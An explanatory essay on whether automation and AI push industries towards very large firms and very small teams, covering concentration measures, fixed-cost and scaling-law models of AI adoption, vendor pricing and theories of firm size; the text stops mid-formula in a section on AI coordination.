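# Does automation favour very large firms and very small teams? Theory and evidence on industry polarisation

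## What industry polarisation means and how it is measured

Industry polarisation means that very large and very small firms gain share in an industry while mid-sized firms lose it. Some business writers expect automation (the use of machines or software for work that people used to do), and especially artificial intelligence (AI), to cause it. The management writer Jurgen Appelo gives the popular version in *Forget Downsizing, Try Widesizing*. He pictures a barbell-shaped economy in which a few firms grow because AI makes scale in data, distribution and computing power more valuable, while countless tiny firms live off what one skilled person can now deliver. He describes the company in between as "too big to be nimble and too small to compete on raw infrastructure".

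The claim has three parts, and each could hold without the others:

1. Large firms gain structural advantages from automation, meaning advantages that come from size itself.
2. Small teams become able to do work that once needed many people.
3. Mid-sized firms lose ground.

Large firms and small teams can gain at the same time because size lowers some costs and raises others. A large firm spreads the price of an expensive system over more sales, but it also has higher coordination costs, meaning the time, lost information and misaligned effort that grow as more people or AI agents work together. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) gives the example of a team that builds and documents a software product. Two people working side by side can keep the whole design in their heads, while twenty people in subteams sit in meetings, lose detail at each handover, and drift towards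 goals of their own. A tool that lets two people do the work of twenty avoids these problems, and large firms can still spread their costs over more sales.

The two gains may also fall in different parts of an industry. *The Headless Firm* (2026), a paper on AI and the boundaries of companies, suggests that the supply of AI models and cloud computing may concentrate while the market for applications built on them fragments. *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026) models both effects within a single industry. When AI becomes cheaper in the model, the large firms that already use it produce at lower cost and expand, and some smaller firms start to use it. The polarisation claim combines parts of two futures that *The Macroeconomics of Artificial Intelligence* (Brynjolfsson and Unger, 2023) treated as alternatives, one in which only the largest firms use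 AI intensively and another in which freely available models give small businesses the same technology.

Automation can help very large firms and very small teams without shrinking the middle. Mid-sized firms must lose market share if both ends gain it, but a more capable small team may not gain share, or may gain it from a very large firm. For example, a two-person design studio that works twice as fast may end up charging half as much per job, or it may take its new customers from a giant. Mid-sized firms can also buy machines. In the model in *Automation and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Firooz, Liu and Wang, 2025), medium-sized firms win sales back from the largest once robots become cheap enough.

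### Costs, markups and the labour share

A fixed cost is one that a firm pays once, whatever its output, and marginal cost is the cost of one more unit. Suppose a software company spends $1 million to build a product and $1 to serve each customer. Its average cost is $101 per customer with 10,000 customers and $2 with a million. Returns to scale describe how output changes when all inputs grow by the same proportion. They are increasing when output grows by a larger proportion than inputs. The software company has increasing returns because it can double its customers without doubling its spending.

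The markup is the ratio of a firm's price to its marginal cost. Under perfect competition it equals 1, and economists often read a higher figure as a sign of market power. But Basu (2019) cautions in *Are Price-Cost Markups Rising in the United States?* that a firm with high fixed costs and low marginal costs has to charge more than marginal cost to stay in business. For example, a software company with fixed costs of $1 million, a marginal cost of $1 per customer and a million customers breaks even at a price of $2, so its markup is 2 and its profit is zero.

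The labour share is the part of a firm's or an economy's income that workers receive. Basu derives its link to the markup from the assumption that firms minimise their costs:

labour share = (output elasticity of labour) ÷ markup

The output elasticity of labour is the percentage by which output rises when a firm uses 1 percent more labour. If it is 0.6, workers receive 60 percent of revenue at a markup of 1 and 50 percent at a markup of 1.2. The labour share can therefore fall because firms charge higher markups or because machines take over tasks and lower the elasticity. A superstar firm, a term that Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) use, is a highly productive firm with a large and growing market share and a low labour share.

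### Concentration of sales, of jobs, and in one place

Concentration is the share of an industry's sales, or of its jobs, that its largest firms hold. Researchers often report the share of the top four firms or of the top 1 percent. Another standard measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage market shares of all firms. The U.S. Department of Justice, in *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024), gives the example of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent, which produce an HHI of 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600. A market with a single firm scores 10,000, the maximum. US competition agencies call a market moderately concentrated between 1,000 and 1,800 points and highly concentrated above that.

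Basu notes that a rise in any of these measures is equally consistent with growing market power and with efficient firms winning customers from inefficient ones. A rise therefore does not prove that competition has weakened.

When machines replace workers, sales can become much more concentrated while jobs barely do. Suppose an industry has 1,000 workers and sales of $1,000 million, and its largest firm has 40 percent of each. The firm automates, raises its sales to $500 million and cuts its staff from 400 to 350, while its rivals shrink to $500 million in sales and 500 workers. The largest firm's share of sales rises from 40 to 50 percent, but its share of jobs rises only from 40 to 41 percent (350 of 850). Firooz, Liu and Wang include this mechanism in their model, in which large firms expand with robots more than with people. For the same reason, Ma, Zhang and Zimmermann (2026), in *Business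 Concentration around the World*, track sales, net income, equity capital and employment separately.

Measured concentration also depends on the geographic area covered. Timothy Taylor's *The Growth of Big Business* (Conversable Economist, 2026) compares two hypothetical markets. The first has 3,143 firms, one in each US county. The second has five firms, all of which compete in every county. If the firms in each market are of equal size, the national HHI is about 3 in the first market and 2,000 in the second. Yet a shopper who buys close to home faces a monopoly in the first (a local HHI of 10,000) and a choice of five sellers in the second. Competition agencies therefore define a relevant market before they calculate shares, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *Guideline 1* requires.

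National and local concentration can move in opposite directions, as Rossi-Hansberg, Sarte and Trachter (2021) explain in *Diverging Trends in National and Local Concentration*. A national chain that opens a branch in a new town increases its share of the country's sales. The branch also adds a competitor in the town, so local concentration falls if the existing shops survive, but rises if the branch drives them out.

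Average local concentration can fall even when every local market becomes more concentrated, because jobs can shift towards less concentrated industries. *Local and National Concentration Trends in Jobs and Sales* (Autor, Patterson and Van Reenen, 2023) separates this shift from changes within industries. Suppose the local HHI is 6,000 for steel mills and 1,000 for hair salons, and each industry employs half of the workers. The average is 3,500. If both HHIs then rise by a tenth while steel's share of jobs drops to a fifth, the average falls to 2,200. With each industry's weight held at its starting level, the average rises to 3,850.

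### What the index misses

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of squared market shares, can fall even as an industry polarises. Suppose two firms have 35 percent of a market each and three have 10 percent each, which gives an HHI of 2,750. If thirty firms with 1 percent each replace the three mid-sized firms, the index falls to 2,480. By this measure the market is slightly less concentrated, although no mid-sized firms remain. Because shares are squared, the two leaders contribute 2,450 points in both cases, while the three mid-sized firms contribute 300 points and the thirty small firms that replace them contribute 30.

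In that example the leaders only maintain their position. Full polarisation requires them to grow, in which case the index can rise or fall.

| Industry | Two largest firms | Other firms | HHI | Share of top four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 35% each | three at 10% | 2,750 | 90% |
| Small firms replace the middle | 35% each | thirty at 1% | 2,480 | 72% |
| Leaders grow a little as well | 37% each | twenty-six at 1% | 2,764 | 76% |
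| Leaders grow more | 40% each | twenty at 1% | 3,220 | 82% |

When the two leaders have 37 percent each, the HHI is almost unchanged, although the industry has polarised completely. The top-four share also fails to show the polarisation. It falls in all three cases, even when the leaders' combined share rises from 70 to 80 percent, because the third and fourth largest firms now have only 1 percent each.

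Measuring polarisation requires data on the whole firm-size distribution at two or more dates, including the number of firms of each size and each size class's share of sales and jobs. The way these data are grouped can still mislead, as an older debate in development economics about the "missing middle" of mid-sized firms in poor countries shows. Hsieh and Olken (2014), in *The Missing "Missing Middle"*, traced the idea to tables that sort workers into three classes of firm. In Indonesian manufacturing in 2006, firms with fewer than 10 workers had 54 percent of the jobs, firms with 10 to 49 had 12 percent, and larger firms had 34 percent, which suggests a missing middle. But when Hsieh and Olken plotted all firms in steps of ten workers, the number of firms declined smoothly with size, and large firms were scarce too. The apparent gap came from the combination of counting workers instead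 of firms and using only three broad size classes.

Tybout replied in *The Missing Middle, Revisited* (2014) that the middle of the firm-size distribution can be too thin even if the distribution doesn't have two peaks. He compared each country with a Pareto curve, under which the share of firms with fewer than *x* workers is 1 − *x*^(−*k*). *k* is larger where small firms are more common. Under this curve, firms with between *a* and *b* workers employ a share *a*^(1−*k*) − *b*^(1−*k*) of the workforce. In Indonesia, the share employed by firms with 10 to 49 workers was 8.5 percentage points below the prediction. In data that put the middle at 50 to 200 workers, the shortfall was 4.8 points.

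Tybout's test is the better one here, since an industry can polarise a good deal before it has two peaks, but its result depends on the benchmark and the cut-offs. A claim about change over time has a more natural benchmark, the same industry at an earlier date. A careful study would also try several cut-offs and measure size in more than one way. A company with twenty staff and $100 million in sales is small by headcount but not by sales, and a firm that automates can drop from the medium-sized group to the small one by headcount without losing any customers.

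### Three different middles

People who write about a shrinking "middle" may mean mid-sized firms, middle managers or middle-wage jobs. Middle managers rank between the top of a firm and its front-line staff, while middle-wage jobs are in the middle of the wage distribution, whatever the size of the employer. One of these groups can shrink while the others do not. A large bank that removes a layer of supervisors has fewer middle managers and may gain market share as a result. If a mid-sized factory closes and its machinists find the same work at the same pay with a larger competitor, the industry has lost a mid-sized firm but no middle-wage jobs.

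Testing whether mid-sized firms are being squeezed requires data on each size class's share of sales and jobs, and records that follow individual firms. The records show why firms leave the mid-sized class. Some fail, shrink or are bought by a larger firm, but others grow large, which is not evidence of a squeeze. The number of mid-sized firms can also fall because fewer small firms grow into the class.

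Measuring middle management requires data from inside firms on the number of managers, the number of management layers, and the span of control (the number of people who report to one manager). Occupational statistics and job advertisements also help, though job titles vary widely between companies.

Job polarisation means that high-wage and low-wage jobs grow while middle-wage jobs shrink. Economists measure it by ranking occupations by pay and seeing which parts of the ranking gain or lose employment. Brynjolfsson and Unger connect it with computers that took over routine middle-income work. Job polarisation is separate from industry polarisation, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

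### What each kind of evidence can show

Economists use models to work out what follows from a set of assumptions, such as whether both ends of an industry could grow together or at what point an effect reverses. A model cannot establish that these things are happening. Imas and colleagues stress that their scenarios are "not empirical forecasts". Calibration, which means choosing a model's numbers to match known facts, makes its predictions more plausible but does not test the mechanism behind them.

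Randomised experiments randomly choose which people or teams get a tool, so a difference in results beyond chance comes from the tool. They offer the cleanest evidence on whether small teams become more capable, but greater capability may not change market share. If every competitor has the same tool, the whole gain may go to customers through lower prices, and firms' shares may stay the same.

Surveys measure AI adoption by asking firms whether they use AI in their work, as the US Census Bureau does in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The results depend heavily on how the question is worded. A firm may answer "yes" because it has rebuilt a production line or because one employee drafts emails with a chatbot, and a firm with 5,000 staff is more likely to have at least one such employee than a firm with five. Some researchers instead infer adoption from other data. Firooz, Leduc and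 Liu use the share of a firm's job advertisements that ask for AI skills, which misses a five-person studio that buys an AI subscription and hires nobody.

Business records, such as censuses, tax files and company accounts, are the main source on whether the middle is shrinking because they track sales and staff over years, but their coverage is incomplete. Compustat, a database used in many studies of concentration, covers only publicly listed firms, so it leaves out most small and mid-sized ones. The US Economic Census covers all employers in the sectors it includes, but it runs only every five years and omits imports and people who work alone. The private National Establishment Time Series does include one-person enterprises, which make up about a quarter of its total, though Autor, Patterson and Van Reenen raise concerns about its accuracy for very small establishments and very large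 firms. Even with accurate records, finding that firms that adopt AI grow faster does not by itself show whether AI caused the growth or growing firms were more likely to buy it.

A case study of a firm with ten staff and the sales of a company of five hundred shows that such a firm can exist, but not how many others tried and failed. Case studies are more useful for tracing causes. For example, when a mid-sized firm loses a contract, its managers usually know whether the winner was a very large firm or a very small team, which concentration statistics don't record.

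## Why automation can favour large firms

Machines and software often carry a fixed cost, which a large firm can spread over more output. Suppose a product costs $10 a unit to make by hand, while an automated line costs $1 million a year plus $6 a unit. The line saves $4 on each unit, so it saves money overall if the firm makes more than 250,000 units a year. A firm that makes 1 million units automates and cuts its average cost to $7. A firm that makes 100,000 would spend $16 a unit with the line, so it keeps making the product by hand at $10.

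| Units a year | Cost by hand | Cost with the line | Cheaper method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $10 | $16 | By hand |
| 250,000 | $10 | $10 | No difference |
| 500,000 | $10 | $8 | The line |
| 1 million | $10 | $7 | The line |
| 10 million | $10 | $6.10 | The line |

The same calculation works for any machine or program:

break-even volume = F ÷ (h − m)

Here F is the yearly fixed cost, h is the cost of a unit made by hand and m is the marginal cost of an automated unit. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2024) calls the AI version of this break-even volume the minimum viable scale. Higher wages lower the break-even volume because they raise h. If hand production cost $12 a unit, for example, the line would pay for itself above about 167,000 units a year. A cheaper line also lowers the break-even volume, which is how medium-sized firms catch up in the model of Firooz, Liu and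 Wang.

These cost differences affect market shares once firms compete on price. If the price falls to $9, the firm with 1 million units earns $2 on each and the firm with 500,000 earns $1. The firm with 100,000 loses $1 a unit and must close unless it finds customers who will pay more. At $7.50, the firm with 500,000 units also loses money. Coordination costs may offset part of the largest firm's advantage, but the fixed cost by itself favours larger firms and leaves the smallest worst off. This is a reason to expect concentration, but not to expect tiny firms to gain as well.

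Hubmer and Restrepo (2023), in *Not a Typical Firm*, describe such a fixed cost in a car factory. To automate welding, a firm must buy robots and pay engineers to reorganise the plant, redesign some products and program the machines. It pays for the engineering once and can reuse the plans and software when it adds robots or equips another factory. For industrial robots, the engineering costs far more than the robot system itself. If the firm then automates another process, such as painting, it pays a new fixed cost.

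Automating each task has its own fixed cost, so whether it pays off depends on how often a firm performs the task, and headcount is only a rough guide to that. A twenty-person workshop that only welds bicycle frames may reach the break-even volume for a welding robot, while a manufacturer with 2,000 staff and hundreds of different products may not.

### Cheaper machines and the labour share, 1982–2012

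The labour share of US manufacturing fell by 20 percentage points between 1982 and 2012, yet the labour share of the median manufacturing firm rose from 71 to 74 percent. If machines had replaced workers in every firm, the typical firm's share would have fallen too. Autor, Dorn and colleagues therefore looked to superstar firms, whose low labour shares pull down the total as they win sales. Hubmer and Restrepo (*American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics*, 2026) show that automation can produce the same pattern if it involves fixed costs.

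In one model, a firm makes its product by completing a range of tasks, ordered from those best suited to machines to those best suited to workers. The firm must pay a fixed cost for each task it automates. When equipment gets cheaper, machines can do more of the tasks at a lower cost than workers. The most productive firms, which also sell the most, save enough to cover the fixed costs of automating nearly all of these tasks. Smaller firms would save too little, so they leave the tasks to workers.

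The labour share falls in the firms that automate, because their workers do fewer of the tasks. These firms have the largest sales, so the share falls for the industry as a whole. The share rises in a firm that automates nothing new. Suppose such a firm spends $60 on labour and $40 on machines for each unit, and the price of machines halves. If it needs the same machines as before, it now spends $60 and $20, and labour's share of its costs rises from 60 to 75 percent. Firms in the model can replace some labour with machines, so the effect is smaller, but rising wages add to it.

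Hubmer and Restrepo chose the size of the fixed cost to match the US Annual Business Survey, which covers 300,000 firms. In that survey, the largest 1 percent of firms in an industry were 1.71 times as likely to use automation technologies as firms just above the middle of the size range. They then fed into their model the fall in the price of capital goods, which was about two-thirds in manufacturing after adjusting for quality. This fall could both make new tasks worth automating and make existing machines cheaper, and they chose the mix of the two effects that reproduced the 20-point drop in the labour share.

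Hubmer and Restrepo's model can also be tested against facts they did not use to set it up. In a version where every firm charges the same markup, cheaper capital raises the sales share of the top 1.1 percent of manufacturers by 10.5 log points, compared with 14 in the data for the top four firms in each industry. (A rise of 14 log points takes a share of 40 percent to about 46 percent.) Sales also become more concentrated than employment, as in the data. When Hubmer and Restrepo removed the fixed cost, concentration fell slightly, and the median firm's labour share dropped by 20 points along with the total. This suggests that the fixed cost makes large firms pull ahead in the model.

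Accounts of listed companies support this. In the 1970s, a 1 percent increase in capital raised output by 0.11 percent at the largest manufacturers and by a similar amount at smaller ones. By the 2000s, the gain had risen to 0.31 percent at the largest firms but had changed much less at smaller ones. Hubmer and Restrepo's model produces a rise of the same size, although they did not fit the model to it.

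Hubmer and Restrepo's second version adds a rival explanation, which they call market access. Each firm can reach more customers, for instance through online platforms, so it faces more competitors for each customer. Markups fall within firms, but sales shift towards the most productive firms, which charge the highest markups. They then calculated how much of each sector's history they could reproduce with each force alone.

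| Sector | Concentration: actual change | With cheaper capital only | With market access only | Labour share: actual change | With cheaper capital only | With market access only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | +14.0 | +7.8 | +7.0 | −19.9 | −20.9 | +0.4 |
| Retail | +54.6 | +6.5 | +48.0 | −12.7 | −12.2 | −2.2 |
| Wholesale | +20.2 | +4.8 | +16.3 | −4.5 | −4.8 | +0.5 |
| Utilities and transport | +10.8 | +2.5 | +8.0 | −2.8 | −2.9 | +0.2 |

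Changes in concentration are in log points, and changes in the labour share are in percentage points. The period is 1982–2012, except for utilities and transport, where it starts in 1992. The columns do not add up exactly because the two forces interact.

Cheaper capital explains nearly all of the fall in the labour share in every sector, but much less of the rise in concentration. In manufacturing it explains a little over half of that rise, although the paper's introduction gives the figure as almost all. In other sectors it explains between an eighth and a quarter. Retail chains grew mainly because they reached more customers.

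The calculation assumes that no other force was at work, and Hubmer and Restrepo describe the results of the simpler version as "possibility results". The split also understates the role of technology as a whole, because information technology helps leading firms enter more markets and the model counts that under market access. Neither force favours very small firms over mid-sized ones, so the model can explain concentration but not a shift towards both very large and very small firms.

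### Why AI's advantage depends on scale

Training an AI model is also a fixed cost. Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) argued in *Beyond AI Exposure* that measures of whether AI could affect a job cannot predict how fast firms will automate it, because a system that works may still cost more than the people it replaces. If an AI system costs $200,000 to train and then 1 cent to check each photograph, a firm with 100,000 photographs pays $2.01 a photograph, compared with 20 cents for a worker.

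In *AI and Scale*, Lashkari, Li and colleagues (2026) built a model of the US economy around this trade-off and applied it to computer vision, meaning AI that interprets images. They separated the cost of training, which a firm pays once, from the cost of inference, which it pays each time it runs the AI model on a new image. They estimated both using scaling laws, which are regular patterns in how an AI model's performance improves with more data, computing power and size. They measured these patterns in an experiment with fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a particular task.

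To estimate how good the AI had to be at each job, Lashkari and colleagues used a language model to rate how complex each vision task in the economy is and how many errors it tolerates. They used the scaling law to convert those ratings into an amount of computing, and the price of computing to convert that into dollars. They then set their economic model to match the share of US firms that used computer vision in 2023 and projected it forward using the trend in computing prices.

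A related study, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, which shares two authors with *AI and Scale*, gives a scaling law in full:

remaining uncertainty = e^*k* × (α/*D*^*a* + β/*T*^*b* + σ/*M*^*c* + *G*)

*D* is the amount of training data, *T* is the number of training steps and *M* is the size of the model. The other letters are constants that depend on how many categories the system must tell apart. Uncertainty is the doubt about the right answer left for a person to resolve, and Li and colleagues assume that the person's working time shrinks in proportion to it. Because the powers *a*, *b* and *c* are all below 1, each doubling of data, steps or size removes less uncertainty than the one before.

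For a task with 500 categories, a small set-up saves 35 percent of the human work. A set-up with four times the data, five times the training steps and a model twenty times as large saves 75 percent. With only two categories, the same two set-ups save 80 and 91 percent. High accuracy on a complicated task is therefore expensive, and much of the expense is fixed. A firm with a large volume of work can spread that expense over more work, so it can afford to automate more tasks and to use a more accurate system for each.

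Task complexity limits automation far more in some occupations than in others. Li and colleagues calculate that if all firms in an industry group shared their systems, computer vision could profitably do 24 percent of the work of airport security screeners, whose visual tasks involve 15 categories or fewer. Zoologists spend 13 percent of their time on visual tasks, but even with shared systems computer vision could profitably do only 6 percent of their work, because those tasks involve more than 250 categories.

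In many models of automation, the type of task alone determines whether machines or workers do it. Machines have a comparative advantage in some tasks, meaning that they are cheaper relative to workers there than in other tasks. In *AI and Scale*, that advantage also depends on how much of the task a firm has to do. Scale explains about 63 percent of the variation in AI's comparative advantage across vision tasks in the May 2026 version of the paper, down from roughly three-quarters in a March draft. The change suggests that the exact figure is sensitive to modelling choices, but scale explains most of the variation in both versions.

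The model projects that 23 percent of US firms, with 60 percent of all employment, will use computer vision by 2035. The average adopter would then have about five times as many workers as the average non-adopter. The labour share falls at first and later recovers, because replacing workers becomes harder once AI has taken over the most suitable tasks. The projections cover only one technology and depend on computing prices continuing to fall as they have. They also describe which firms adopt AI, but not how many customers those firms would take from others.

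### Software, data and finance

Physical machines wear out and can serve only a limited number of customers. A second factory needs its own welding robots, even if it can reuse the first factory's instructions for them. Software isn't limited in this way, so a program that plans deliveries for one shop can also do it for two thousand.

De Ridder (2024), in *Market Power and Innovation in the Intangible Economy*, studies what happens when firms rely more on intangible inputs (assets without physical form, such as software). Intangibles lower marginal costs and raise fixed costs. An earlier version of the paper supports this with company data, in which fixed costs make up a larger share of total costs when firms invest more in software and information technology. Firms that are good at using intangibles can undercut their rivals, and other firms become less willing to enter their markets.

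For example, the established firm selling 1 million units of the $10 product can charge $9 and still make a healthy profit. A newcomer with 100,000 customers loses money at that price, both by hand and with its own line. It would need more than 333,000 customers to break even. De Ridder estimated his model on French and US company data and found that intangibles first raise productivity and then slow its growth. Leaders' markups rise, but in a World Economic Forum (2019) column he cautions, much as Basu does, that part of the rise only covers higher fixed costs.

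Data can work in a similar way, because a firm collects them as a by-product of selling. A large online shop records millions of orders and returns, and can use them to train a system that predicts demand. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, argues that AI systems improve with data and use, which could strengthen the lead of firms that are already ahead, but this general essay does not test the idea. An MIT thesis, *The Economic Advantage of Computer Vision Over Human Labor*, offers some quantitative support. It finds that data were the main driver of the cost of developing computer vision systems, so firms that already had data started ahead.

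Experiments by Li and colleagues suggest that this head start is limited. In their four test cases, 1 percent more training data increased the human work saved by between 0.006 and 0.023 percent. For the 500-category task, 1 percent more training steps increased the work saved by between 0.11 and 0.54 percent. A rival would still need enough examples to begin, but having fewer than the leader would then make little difference. These experiments used systems that sort images into categories, and extra data may be worth more for other tasks, such as predicting what a particular customer will buy.

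Large firms may also find it easier to raise money. Suppose the automated line costs $4 million upfront and lasts four years, which is the same $1 million a year. A firm that makes 1 million units a year saves $4 million a year and recovers the money in twelve months. A firm that makes 300,000 units saves $1.2 million a year and takes three years and four months. Both projects pay off over the full four years, but the smaller firm loses money if a better machine makes the line obsolete after three. A cautious lender would charge that firm more or refuse the loan.

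Lenzu (2026), in *AI’s Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises*, reports that capital investment by America's largest technology firms exceeded their earnings from operations in the third quarter of 2025, which had never happened before. Few other companies could spend on that scale. Much of this money goes into building AI that other businesses will use, so the spending helps to explain why few firms can compete to supply AI, but it is weak evidence that a mid-sized manufacturer cannot get a loan for a machine.

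### When a vendor pays the fixed cost

A small firm can automate without paying the fixed cost if a vendor pays it instead. Suppose the vendor charges its customers $7.50 for every unit they make with its system. The firm that makes 100,000 units cuts its cost from $10 to $7.50 a unit. The firm that makes 1 million units still does better with its own line at $7, but its advantage over the small firm shrinks from $3 a unit to 50 cents. Building a line is now cheaper than using the vendor's system only above about 667,000 units. If the vendor has the same costs as everyone else, it also needs about that volume to break even, but it can get there by selling to seven firms that make 100,000 units each.

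Li and colleagues estimated how much this matters for computer vision. They identified 420 visual tasks in 263 occupations and surveyed 3,778 people familiar with such work about how accurate it has to be. They then compared the cost of AI with what workers are paid for the visual part of these tasks. If every firm had to build its own systems, it would be worthwhile to automate work accounting for 10.8 percent of that pay, and over 99.99 percent of firms would automate nothing. If the firms in each industry group shared one system for each task, the share of pay worth automating would be 96.7 percent. A single system for the whole economy would raise it to 99.6 percent. Even then, the savings would be less than 4 percent of all US pay, since most work isn't visual.

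So small firms are at a disadvantage in this calculation almost entirely because they have to develop their own systems. This result depends on one system suiting every firm that performs a task, and Li and colleagues treat the economy-wide case as an upper bound. But two factories that inspect metal parts may use different cameras, make different parts and need to detect different defects. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* calls the work of adapting a general system to a particular use the "last mile", and warns that many firms are too small to justify the cost.

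MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us*, a report on a workshop of economists, shows how a fixed cost can disappear from one part of a project but remain in another. A bank that wants a chatbot to answer customers needs computing power and a model that knows its products. Rebekah Dix and her co-authors found that cloud computing makes computing power a variable cost, because the bank can rent more capacity when more customers write in. But the bank must still fine-tune the model on its own records, which may not be worth the money if it has few customers.

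Buying AI may also bring smaller benefits than building it. At the same workshop, Flavio Calvino and Luca Fontanelli presented survey data from France in which firms that developed their own AI were larger and younger than those that bought it. The developers became more productive with AI. This could be because custom systems work better, or because firms with good engineers and equipment are more likely to build their own.

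The need for customisation may be shrinking. Li and colleagues note that firms increasingly start from foundation models, large systems already trained for many purposes, and that these are good enough for some tasks without changes. A firm that can use such a model unchanged pays little beyond its subscription and the staff time spent learning to use it. Both vision studies based their estimates on models that needed extra training for each task. Li and colleagues expect the same economic logic to apply to language models, but they did not measure it. The vision figures probably overstate the advantage of large firms in office work that a general language model can do from written instructions.

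How much a small firm gains from a vendor depends on the price it pays. In the example, a vendor without competitors could charge $9.90 a unit, so the small firm would save only 10 cents and most of the benefit from automation would go to the vendor. If several vendors offered similar systems, the price would fall towards the cost of providing them. Andrey Fradkin's work, also from the MIT FutureTech workshop, suggests that language models are closer to the competitive case. On OpenRouter, where users can easily switch between different companies' models, a leading model typically stays ahead for only a few months.

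## Why AI can make small teams sufficient, and when large firms could return

If fixed costs were all that mattered, the largest firm in every industry would keep growing until it had no rivals. Frank Knight remarked in 1933 that the prospect of a monopoly gives every firm a reason to expand indefinitely. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) traces the usual explanation of why firms stop growing to Robinson and Ronald Coase, who argued in the 1930s that the difficulty of coordination limits a firm's size.

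Coase compared two ways to get a job done. A firm can buy the work from outside, which brings the transaction costs of finding a supplier, agreeing a price and enforcing a contract, or it can hire someone and manage the work itself. Suppose a bakery chain needs its accounts done. An outside accountant charges $50,000, and finding and checking one costs $10,000 of the owners' time. An employee costs $50,000 in pay and $15,000 in management, so the chain buys the service. If AI halved only the management cost, the chain would hire the employee and grow, but if it also halved the transaction cost, the chain would still buy the service. In Coase's theory, whether AI makes firms larger or smaller therefore depends on which cost falls further.

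Each manager can supervise only so many people, so bigger firms need more layers of management, which makes them harder to run. In a 1967 model by Oliver Williamson, each layer carries out only part of what the layer above intended. Suppose each manager supervises ten people and 90 percent of the intention survives each layer. A firm with 1,000 front-line workers has three layers of managers, and 73 percent of the original intention reaches the bottom. With a million workers and six layers, only 53 percent does. If an AI system passed on instructions and reports more accurately, so that 97 percent survived each layer, 83 percent would reach the bottom of the million-worker firm, making a larger firm workable.

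### Experts, workers and hard problems

In a model that Luis Garicano published in 2000, firms exist to save experts' time. Workers do the jobs, solve the problems they can, and pass the rest up to someone who knows more. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, described his role this way in 1924: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions."

Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, add AI to this model. They start from the number of workers that one expert can support:

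workers per expert = 1 ÷ (*h* × (1 − *z*))

Here *z* is the share of problems that a worker solves alone, and *h* is the time the expert spends on one question, as a fraction of the time a worker spends on one job. If *h* is 0.5 and workers solve 60 percent of their problems alone, one expert can support five workers. If the expert can solve 90 percent of all problems, the team completes 4.5 jobs in the time the same six people would complete 3.9 working separately. Workers who solve 80 percent of their problems alone ask half as many questions, so the expert can support ten.

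Ide and Talamàs model AI as a technology that turns computing power into any number of agents with identical knowledge. The agents can do jobs, answer questions or work alone. In their model, AI's effect on firms depends on whether it is basic, with a worker's knowledge, or advanced, with an expert's.

Basic AI makes routine work cheap, so firms want more people who can handle the exceptions. The best human workers become experts, and the existing top experts switch to supervising AI. In Ide and Talamàs's main illustration, *h* is 0.5 and knowledge is spread evenly across the population. Before AI, the top expert can support eight or nine of the best human workers, who solve about 76 percent of their problems themselves. An AI agent that solves only 42.5 percent needs help more often, so the same expert can support only three or four. In a December 2024 version of their paper, Ide and Talamàs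 conclude that basic AI leads to smaller and less productive firms, whose workers also solve fewer problems without help.

Advanced AI has the opposite effect. In the same illustration, an AI that solves 85 percent of problems rarely needs help, so the top expert can support about 13 agents, more than the largest team before AI. AI also answers questions from the least knowledgeable workers, and some human experts go back to routine work. Firms become larger and more productive. In a May 2024 version of their paper, Ide and Talamàs note that some of the new firms would produce more than any firm did before AI while employing a single human expert.

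The best experts gain in both cases because they can use AI to apply their knowledge more widely. The least knowledgeable people gain only if AI is good enough to give them better or cheaper help. Someone who knows as much as the AI always loses, because firms will pay no more for that person than for an AI agent. If AI can only give advice, the least knowledgeable people gain the most, though total output is lower than if AI could also do jobs itself.

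These results depend on Ide and Talamàs's assumption that computing power is plentiful compared with human time. They also assume that every firm can rent the same AI at the same price and that firms have no fixed costs. No firm can then use AI to keep rivals out, so the model can explain how many workers a firm has but not why it would dominate a market.

The model also ranks people and AI on a single scale of knowledge, so whichever knows more can solve every problem the other can. Ide and Talamàs drop this assumption in *The Turing Valley* (2024), where each problem requires two kinds of knowledge. Suppose a person knows enough for 90 percent of the legal side of problems and 40 percent of the technical side, while an AI has the reverse strengths. If the two kinds of difficulty are unrelated, each solves 36 percent of problems alone, but together they solve 81 percent. One person with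 an AI can then solve problems that neither could solve alone, even if neither is an expert in the usual sense.

### Fewer hand-offs

Work also passes from one specialist to the next, and each transfer takes time. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a sequence of steps. Its example is a data scientist who defines a question, finds the data, analyses them, drafts a report and presents it. AI can do the middle three steps as a chain, in which each step feeds the next and a person checks only the drafted report.

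Checking therefore takes the same time however many steps the chain has, and adding a step adds little time if the AI is reliable. Suppose three specialists would each spend an hour on the middle steps and lose 15 minutes at each of the two hand-offs, for a total of 3.5 hours. With AI, one person spends 30 minutes per attempt on instructions and checking, and starts again if the result is wrong. If the AI gets each step right half the time, all three steps succeed in one attempt out of eight, and the person needs four hours on average, which is more than the specialists need. At 60 percent a step, the average falls to 2.3 hours, and at 90 percent to about 40 minutes.

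An improvement from 30 to 50 percent would change nothing in this firm, while a further improvement to 60 percent would replace three jobs with one. Demirer and colleagues conclude that AI may for some time have little effect on how firms organise work and then change it abruptly. They find partial support in data on what people use AI for. AI tends to do neighbouring steps, and it does a smaller share of the work in occupations where the steps that suit it are scattered. For example, AI can do the research and writing for a lecture in one go, whereas a tutor switches constantly between such work and the student. A language model generated the order of steps in these data, which makes the test less direct.

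### Competence, coordination and the best size for a firm

Imas and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, separate two abilities that most measures of AI progress combine. Competence is skill at the tasks themselves, such as coding or writing. Coordination is the ability to work well with others, for instance by passing on information without losing detail. Competence raises output at every firm size, while coordination determines how output changes as the firm grows. In their main example, a firm with *m* workers, human or AI, has

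output per worker = *L* × e^(φ*m*/(1 + *m*)) × (1 + *m*)^y* ÷ (1 + *m*)

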